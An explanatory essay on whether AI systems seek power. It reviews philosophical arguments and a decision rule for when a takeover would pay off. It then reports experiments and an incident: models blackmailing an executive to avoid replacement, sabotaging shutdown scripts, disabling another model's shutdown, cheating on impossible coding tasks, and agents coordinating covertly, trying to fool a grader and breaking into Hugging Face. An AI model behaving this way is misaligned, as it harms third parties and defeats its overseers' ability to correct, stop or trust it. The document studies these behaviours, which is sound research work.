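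Tarsney thinks survival usually makes an agent more powerful, because a surviving agent can get roughly the same result as dying by doing nothing. Gallow would allow Sia to care about the difference between being dead and being idle. The coffee robot, which cares only about coffee, has no such preference, but a randomly chosen agent might. Much of their disagreement about survival seems to depend on whether we should ignore such preferences.

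Tarsney's results also imply that agents will take some risk to gain power. If a position would help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are, the agent will risk a bad outcome to reach that position, as long as the chance of that outcome is small enough.

Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit these definitions, because nearly every act closes off some possibilities. Suppose the grid system can have either a large battery or a second power line. It might need the battery to get through a short blackout and the line to get through a long one. Neither option gives it everything the other does, so we can't predict its choice without knowing its goal. More generally, Tarsney proves that no measure of power that agents with random goals tend to favour can rank every pair of options.

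Tarsney argues that the problem shrinks when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any result would have every option that any other position could give it. The claim that AI will seek power is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of the most powerful systems. Tarsney leaves open whether this poses a serious danger, because he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train power-seeking out of AI.

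### How much would an AI give up for power?

Even if power is useful for most goals, an AI might not want it enough to destroy humanity for it, as Svarc argued against Cappelen and colleagues. He thinks their conclusion needs a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence. This claim, which he calls *Instrumental Power Risk*, is that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI's best chance of achieving everything it cares about, *even if* this destroys humanity.

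He gives the example of a father who needs some money and influence to look after his children. It doesn't follow that the father should always want more. At some point, another evening at work would do his children more harm than good.

We can see the gap between the two claims by adding a cost to the fork. Suppose again that each ending's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The engineer now stands in the way, so the robot has to injure her before it can turn right. Let *c* be the amount that the robot's goal loses by this. The share of goals that still favour turning right is

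3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

With no penalty for injuring someone, 75% of goals make it worth doing so to reach one of the three rooms. That share falls to 50% with a penalty of 0.25, 27% with a penalty of 0.5 and 8% with a penalty of 0.75, although one of those rooms is still the best ending for three-quarters of the goals in every case.

Concern for the engineer, the effort of overpowering her or the risk of failing could deter the machine. If a very powerful machine had no concern for her and could easily push her aside, almost nothing would deter it and the share would stay near 75%. The example doesn't show which figure is realistic, but it shows that we can't find out by counting the goals for which power is useful.

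Thorstad compares this to his own attitude to money. He has plenty of uses for it, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. His comparison, like Mitchell's remark about people fetching coffee, doesn't show that an AI would have similar scruples. But a misaligned AI isn't necessarily dangerous. One that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would pose little danger.

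Svarc adds that an AI with many goals might also want to defer to people, avoid violence or follow certain procedures. He admits that this is speculation, but so is the assumption that it would want none of these things.

### Systems that miss opportunities

The calculations so far assume an agent that compares its options and picks the best. Grace doubts that AI systems have to work this way to be useful. A system can make some outcome more likely in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, and a smarter one might also open and close the windows. Only a system that took nearly every opportunity would fund research and build a mining empire to control the temperature more reliably.

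Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might do the job very well, but it wouldn't look for new ways to keep the house tidy, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. She also thinks an AI could make plans for Walmart and predict its sales without trying to manipulate everyone's brains, because it would behave like someone who wants the company to make money. How to describe such systems is partly a philosophical question. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

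One reply is that intelligent systems will become more consistent over time because inconsistent preferences can leave them worse off. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. An agent that noticed this would have a reason to change its preferences, and might eventually maximise a single utility function.

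Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction but questions how strong it is and where it leads. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

Customers may not want a perfect maximiser either. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who promotes the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. If AI systems became harder to control as they came closer to maximising, companies would have a reason to stop short. Grace still expects them to go further than is good for society, because other people would suffer some of the harm.

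Her argument has only partly held up. In 2022 she suggested that demand might be mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turned an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Developers now sell agents that plan and work towards an objective, so demand for goal-directed systems has proved strong. But an agent can plan a day's work and still ignore most ways it could gain power, so its ability to plan doesn't show how far along Grace's scale it is.

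### What a takeover would have to offer

Even an AI that weighs all its options has to compare seizing power with the alternatives. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out conditions that must hold for an attempted takeover to be rational. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for the takeover to help. An AI whose only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a week-long takeover.

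After that, it depends on five things: the AI's chance of success, how much it would gain by succeeding, how bad failure would be, how much it objects to the steps involved and how good its best peaceful alternative is. We can combine them in a simplified rule, by which the AI attempts a takeover when

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *K* > *A*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *S* and *F* are the values of success and failure, *K* is how strongly the AI objects to what it would have to do, and *A* is the value of the best alternative, which could be a deal with people.

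An AI's willingness to attempt a takeover can vary while its goal stays the same. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and continuing to work for people is worth 80. If it has no objection to the necessary steps, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 80%. If it dislikes lying and hacking enough to subtract 15 from the value of an attempt, the chance has to be above 95%. But if people are about to delete it, so that its best alternative is worth only 10, it will make the attempt at any chance above 25%, despite the same dislike.

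Carlsmith thinks the classic argument relies heavily on assuming that some AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. With a 99.9% chance of success and no objection to the steps involved, the AI in the example would attempt a takeover unless its alternative was worth at least 99.9% as much as success. This means even a slight preference for being in charge could be enough to motivate an attempt.

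Prohibitions help more when an AI has fewer possible routes to taking over. A very capable AI that was trained never to lie might find a way to take over with misleading statements that it didn't count as lies. A weaker AI that could take over only by lying or hacking into data centres would have fewer ways round such a prohibition, so even a crude aversion to both might stop it. Carlsmith thinks the incentives of these weaker systems matter a great deal, because people could use those systems to help make later, more powerful ones safe.

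The framework assumes that the AI can judge its chances reasonably well. An overconfident AI might attempt a takeover that was a mistake even by its own standards, and could kill people before failing.

### What training actually produces

The share of goals that lead to conflict therefore depends on what the AI could gain, what it would have to do and what people could do to stop it. To predict how often real systems would come into conflict with people, we would need to know whether training tends to give them open-ended goals or ones that can be satisfied, and how they weigh prohibitions against results.

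Researchers have found both kinds of unintended goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to value collecting keys. When there were plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. This goal was open-ended if the agent valued every extra key. Svarc describes a language model that had to evaluate algebraic expressions and ask the user about any unknown variables. It asked at least one question before answering, even when there was nothing left to find out. This goal was harmless, and it was also satiable because one question was enough to satisfy it.

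Such cases don't show how often each kind of goal arises. Svarc notes that many of the cases reported with the algebra example were deliberately designed to go wrong. Thorstad adds that the most striking errors often come from very simple systems, and he expects these errors to become rarer as training covers a wider range of situations.

A useful experiment would give a system access to more resources than its task requires and test whether it takes the extra. The grid controller needs 80 megawatts for its calculation. Testers could make 100 available, without affecting anyone else, and see whether it leaves the other 20 alone or takes them to be slightly surer of finishing. If it took them, testers could raise the price of each extra megawatt to find out how much it would pay for that added certainty.

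Prohibitions are harder to test. Thorstad told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model recognised the prohibition, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real task and the means to break the rule.

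A stronger test would vary how much the system could gain by breaking a rule. For example, testers could check whether a system that won't deceive someone to save a minute would do it to save a week. A system that refused at every level would be treating the rule as fixed. If it gave way once the gain was large enough, a more powerful system might one day have that much to gain. Testers can't offer an AI control of the world, so they have to judge from how it responds to smaller gains.

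## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

Researchers already test for such conflict on a small scale. They give a model a task, threaten to interrupt it, and leave it a way to prevent the interruption by disobeying an instruction or harming someone. Some models have done so. Researchers disagree about why, and the proposed explanations include a drive to survive, persistence with the task, confusion about the instructions, and imitation of machines in fiction. Most of these tests are simulations, but in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into a real company's systems.

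### The assistant and the executive

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments with AI models working at fictional companies. In one scenario, an AI assistant called Alex reads emails showing that a new AI system will soon replace it. Other emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Alex can let the replacement go ahead or threaten to reveal the affair.

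Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested were at least sometimes willing to do harm when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals, according to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The harms included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to a death. Anthropic attributed them to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, but at the time it knew of no such case in real use.

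Blackmail rates have since fallen sharply in Claude models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same evaluation. The company changed its safety training after the Claude 4 models. It warns that training a model on prompts very similar to the test can suppress blackmail there without improving the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

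Newer models may also score well because they recognise the test. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model. In all three scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, the model often wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency, and didn't publish them in full.

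Anthropic has since described less dramatic failures in a follow-up on its Alignment Science blog. In simulated workplaces, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. No one's life or marriage is at stake in these cases, so a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested, and an employer might take longer to notice the harm.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

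Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test in which a model solved a series of maths problems on a computer, in a scenario that involved no villain or secret. Partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the computer down. The model could edit the computer's files, so it could disable the script and keep working.

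Palisade's paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script to finish the task. The results differed a great deal between models and also depended on how the instructions were worded. Oddly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

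The strictest instruction in Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* was to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and to put this above "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance in most models but did not end it. Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

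A team at Google DeepMind then rebuilt the test to find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes five versions, each run 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
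| The same, and that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the 93% of runs outside the 7% include more than sabotage of the script. The model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. When it failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

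The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. The same clarified wording also ended the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with none in 500 runs of each model. The researchers don't claim that this wording would work everywhere, and 1,000 runs without resistance can't rule out rare failures. A model that resisted in 3 of every 1,000 runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting.

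The last row of the table resembles the case of the coffee robot whose owner switches it off when a second robot is already at the counter. The model had finished the maths, so it had nothing to gain by staying on, and it did not resist. An animal afraid of dying would have resisted in that version too, and especially in the version where the model was about to be wiped.

One reader of DeepMind's post objected that this was instrumental convergence. He thought the model recognised that a shutdown would stop it from finishing the task, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. He doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful step that happens to be useful. One of the researchers replied that the tests show only a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown to finish its current task. The tests are not evidence that training has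 given models a general tendency to preserve themselves, though they don't rule it out.

Despite their disagreement, Palisade and DeepMind both think the model resisted for the sake of the task. This supports the view that a machine can resist being switched off without fearing it. But the incentive to resist can be weak, since one clear sentence outweighed it in DeepMind's version of the experiment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that, for twelve of the thirteen models, most of Palisade's results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Evidence that "some models resist in some situations" is far from enough to show that "some future models will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe".

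Another experiment is harder to explain by the task the model was given. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from being shut down. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model with which it had a history of good relations, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing any task. A team at Google DeepMind had found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts lacked such language. If Song's prompts contained no hidden pressure, neither self-preservation nor an unfinished task explains the result. A model that had learned from stories about loyalty to friends might behave this way.

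### Is the model playing a part?

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, including many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that reads about its replacement, a guilty executive and a deadline might continue the story the way such stories usually go. On this role-play reading, Alex's blackmail is not evidence of a wish to survive, because the model may only be playing a character.

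The sensitivity to wording supports the role-play reading but doesn't prove it. A person who badly wanted to live would still want to if someone rephrased the request to die. If a model resists in one version of a scenario and complies in another that presents the same threat, its behaviour may depend more on what the text resembles than on any goal. But a change in behaviour is also compatible with having had goals all along, as when employees act differently after a manager makes clear which of two instructions takes priority.

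Alarming behaviour in AI systems is hard to interpret partly because researchers find it by searching for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* points out that such searches don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, and that it often has a harmless explanation. *Model Incrimination* similarly notes that confusion can produce the same action as a bad motive. Its researchers built six settings in which models misbehave, and practised forming and testing explanations for each.

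*Why did my model do that?* reports that the most effective way to check an explanation of a model's behaviour was to change the prompt or the surroundings and see whether the behaviour changed as the explanation predicted. In one case, DeepSeek R1 deceived people because it was staying consistent with its own earlier behaviour, not because it planned to mislead them.

In another of these settings, a model called Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When researchers continued the conversation and asked whether reading the file had been legitimate, the model said yes 80% of the time. When they presented the same record as somebody else's, it never said yes. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* argued that there may be no fixed fact about the model's motive for either answer to describe, which would be a deeper problem than making excuses. If so, asking a model why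 it did something is a poor way to explain its behaviour.

The main reply to the role-play reading is that a model connected to a real email account sends Kyle a real threat even if it is playing a role. Even if Boudry is right that the word "deception" requires a deceiver with a stake, Kyle would be no better off. Rare and erratic behaviour can also do damage. If a model went wrong in one task out of 10,000 and companies gave it a million tasks a day, it would go wrong 100 times a day.

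Some of the larger fears do depend on an AI having stable goals. An AI could not carry out a takeover lasting months if a change of wording made it abandon the goal, and there would be little point in negotiating a ten-year deal with it. The argument that these systems are only role-playing is therefore stronger against the risk of long-term scheming than against the risk of immediate harm.

### "Desperate" inside Claude

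Anthropic has also looked inside a model for emotions, or at least for something that serves some of the same functions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them a *vector* for each emotion, a list of numbers describing how the activity for that emotion differs from the average.

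Real vectors of this kind are very long, but two numbers can show the idea. Suppose the activity averages 8 and 3 in stories about desperation, and 5 and 3 across all the emotions. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the vector for "desperate", which is 3 and 0. Researchers can then use a method called *steering*, in which they add a small multiple of the vector to the activity while the model is working to strengthen the pattern, or subtract it to weaken the pattern.

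The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, activity along the vectors changed. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model read that it had only minutes left and considered what to do about Kyle.

To find out whether the vectors influence behaviour, the researchers used them to steer the model in the scenario where Alex is about to be replaced, keeping the emails, the threat and the secret the same each time. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it equally far away from "desperate" lowered it to 0%. "Calm" had the opposite effect. Strengthening it lowered the rate to 0%, and weakening it raised the rate to 66%.

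Other emotions had less obvious effects. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then seemed confident and showed few moral doubts. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

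The pattern also held for cheating. In seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when pushed strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when pushed strongly towards it. In one example, the model pushed towards "desperate" cheated in calm, professional prose, so a reader would have seen no sign of the state influencing it.

These results complicate the premise, shared by several people in this debate, that an AI has nothing like emotions. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because of a calculation, and critics such as Boudry reply that a computer has no instincts because natural selection did not produce it. Claude fits neither description well. It did not evolve, but it learned from the writing of people who did, and Sofroniew and colleagues think predicting what people write probably requires representing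 their emotions. A model can acquire some of the behaviour that goes with fear without inheriting the instinct. In the blackmail test, the threat of replacement was not enough to cause blackmail by itself, since the model never resorted to it when the researchers had made the model calmer.

The evidence is mixed on Eden's claim that machines without human emotions would be more dangerous. The model behaved worse when its nervousness was removed but better when its desperation was removed.

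None of this shows that Claude feels desperate. The experiments measure what information the model represents and how that information changes its output, and a system could represent and use information this way without feeling anything. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, much as a novelist can represent a character's panic without feeling it. The researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can use earlier parts of the text to keep track of one. They use the term *functional emotions* and say that these don't imply any subjective experience.

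The evidence on the other side is also limited, because artificially altering a pattern inside a model shows what the pattern can do but not how often it does so in normal use. The blackmail tests also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished version recognised the scenario so readily that it never blackmailed anyone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, an agent must retrieve a hidden answer from a program by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages for each other. Some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

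METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Three researchers from the two AI safety organisations spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

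The trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks, which according to the report made up 93% of those discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without using the intended flaw. But some had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check how they had found the answers. They tried to learn how this grader worked so that they could fool it, and looked to Hugging Face for clues. METR and Redwood Research judged that understanding the grader was a stronger motive for the attack than stealing solutions. OpenAI places more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online, though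 it agrees that reasoning about the grader led many of them to continue.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the grader the agents expected. It checked only the answer, so they could have scored full marks by submitting what they already had. They attacked a company and gained access to some of its private data, but this did not improve their scores.

METR and Redwood Research had GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found interest in the grader in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89. It classified the grader as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had themselves joined the attack. The investigators also could not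 question the internal model.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted the problem but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. But over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

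Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, by running experiments that were likely to crash or end their own run. Sometimes other agents had pressed them to do this. One agent reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational. This behaviour is difficult to reconcile with a strong survival drive. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training that taught agents to work together, and that agents then adopted goals from one another.

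As in the simulations, the agents' behaviour depended on their setting. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the agents had no fixed intent to attack, though they still attacked Hugging Face in the setting OpenAI used.

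OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as did one of the investigators in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When the Effective Altruism Forum republished the post, a reader there suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete a task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can be useful for that. By contrast, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The reader's explanation fits the evidence well, but it is still worrying, because companies give AI agents difficult tasks every day and some of those tasks will turn out to be impossible.

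### Which readings of "without intent" fit?

Almost all of these cases involved *no hostility*. The agents showed no sign of ill will towards Hugging Face, and the models in the maths test had nothing against the person who wanted to shut them down. The closest case to hostile intent is a version of Claude that researchers had made very angry by steering. It exposed Kyle when it would have gained more by threatening him.

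The phrase *no emotions or needs* is harder to apply. If "emotion" means something felt, no experiment has found it in an AI system. If it includes functional emotions, at least one model has them, and they can affect whether it resorts to blackmail or does nothing. The agents at OpenAI wrote excitedly when they found the message board, but neither report on the incident includes measurements of their internal states, so we don't know whether anything like the "desperate" vector was active. As for needs, an agent that ends its own run to help others is not acting as though it needed to survive.

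*Harm foreseen but not aimed at* describes only part of what happened to Hugging Face. By the test that Ward and colleagues propose, the agents intended to get into its systems, because the agents looking for the grader would have had no reason to get in if they had been certain to learn how it worked anyway. The work and worry this caused the company's staff were side effects. In the blackmail case, the threat works only if Kyle is afraid, so his fear is a means rather than a side effect, as the king's death is for the Tyrrell who wants to plunder the body.

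*No goals or intentions at all* fits the evidence worst. The agents changed their methods when something blocked them, whereas Mathbot would have gone on restoring its links whatever happened. One of the main coordinators also lost interest in the attack once its search at Hugging Face turned up nothing useful, as we would expect if it had attacked for a purpose. Instructions and other agents could influence what each agent pursued, and those aims may not have lasted beyond the test, but they still brought the agents into conflict with a company that had no part in it.

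### Telling a goal from an imitation

A system that pursues a goal chooses an action for what it will achieve, while a system that imitates text chooses the action that usually comes next in similar texts. In the blackmail scenario, both lead to the same email, because a threat is useful and is also what usually comes next in such a story. To distinguish between them, an experiment has to vary how useful the threat is independently of how well it fits the story.

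Suppose testers write four versions of a task that a shutdown would interrupt. Two are dramatic, with a boss who plans to wipe the model and boasts about it. The other two mention only routine maintenance. In one dramatic version and one routine version, the model could finish the task by breaking a rule. In the other two, the model can see from the files that breaking the rule would change nothing. The table gives invented rates of rule-breaking for a pure case of each kind.

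| Version | Pursued goal | Imitated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, and breaking the rule helps | 60% | 60% |
| Dramatic, but breaking the rule is useless | 5% | 60% |
| Routine, and breaking the rule helps | 60% | 5% |
| Routine, and breaking the rule is useless | 5% | 5% |

Most existing scenarios resemble the top row, where the two explanations predict the same thing. A real model would probably fall somewhere between the two explanations, and the middle rows would show how closely it matched each one.

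Testers could block the obvious way to complete a task and leave open one that rarely appears in stories, such as correcting the time zone in a calendar. A model pursuing the goal should find this alternative at least some of the time. Testers could also give the model a task that requires it to be shut down, such as checking that a shutdown script works. A model pursuing the task would go ahead, while one pursuing its own survival would have a reason to cheat.

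Such tests are easy to get wrong. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions or small nudges in the setting can produce interesting behaviour that reveals nothing about the model's motives. Changing the story may also change what the model believes about the consequences, or make it suspect that it is being tested. Testers would need many differently worded versions of each story, and they could use internal measurements like the emotion vectors to check whether the drama affected the model in ways its writing did not show.

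A very good imitation would also pass these tests. A model playing a determined engineer might find the calendar because a determined engineer would. To see whether the goal belonged to the model or to the role, testers could keep the task the same and have the model play a cautious clerk in one run and a bored student in the next. If it looked for the calendar in every role, the goal would not depend on the role. If it did so only as the engineer, its developers could reduce the danger by controlling which roles it plays. But anyone in its way while it played the engineer would still have to deal with a machine that looks for another route when they block the first.
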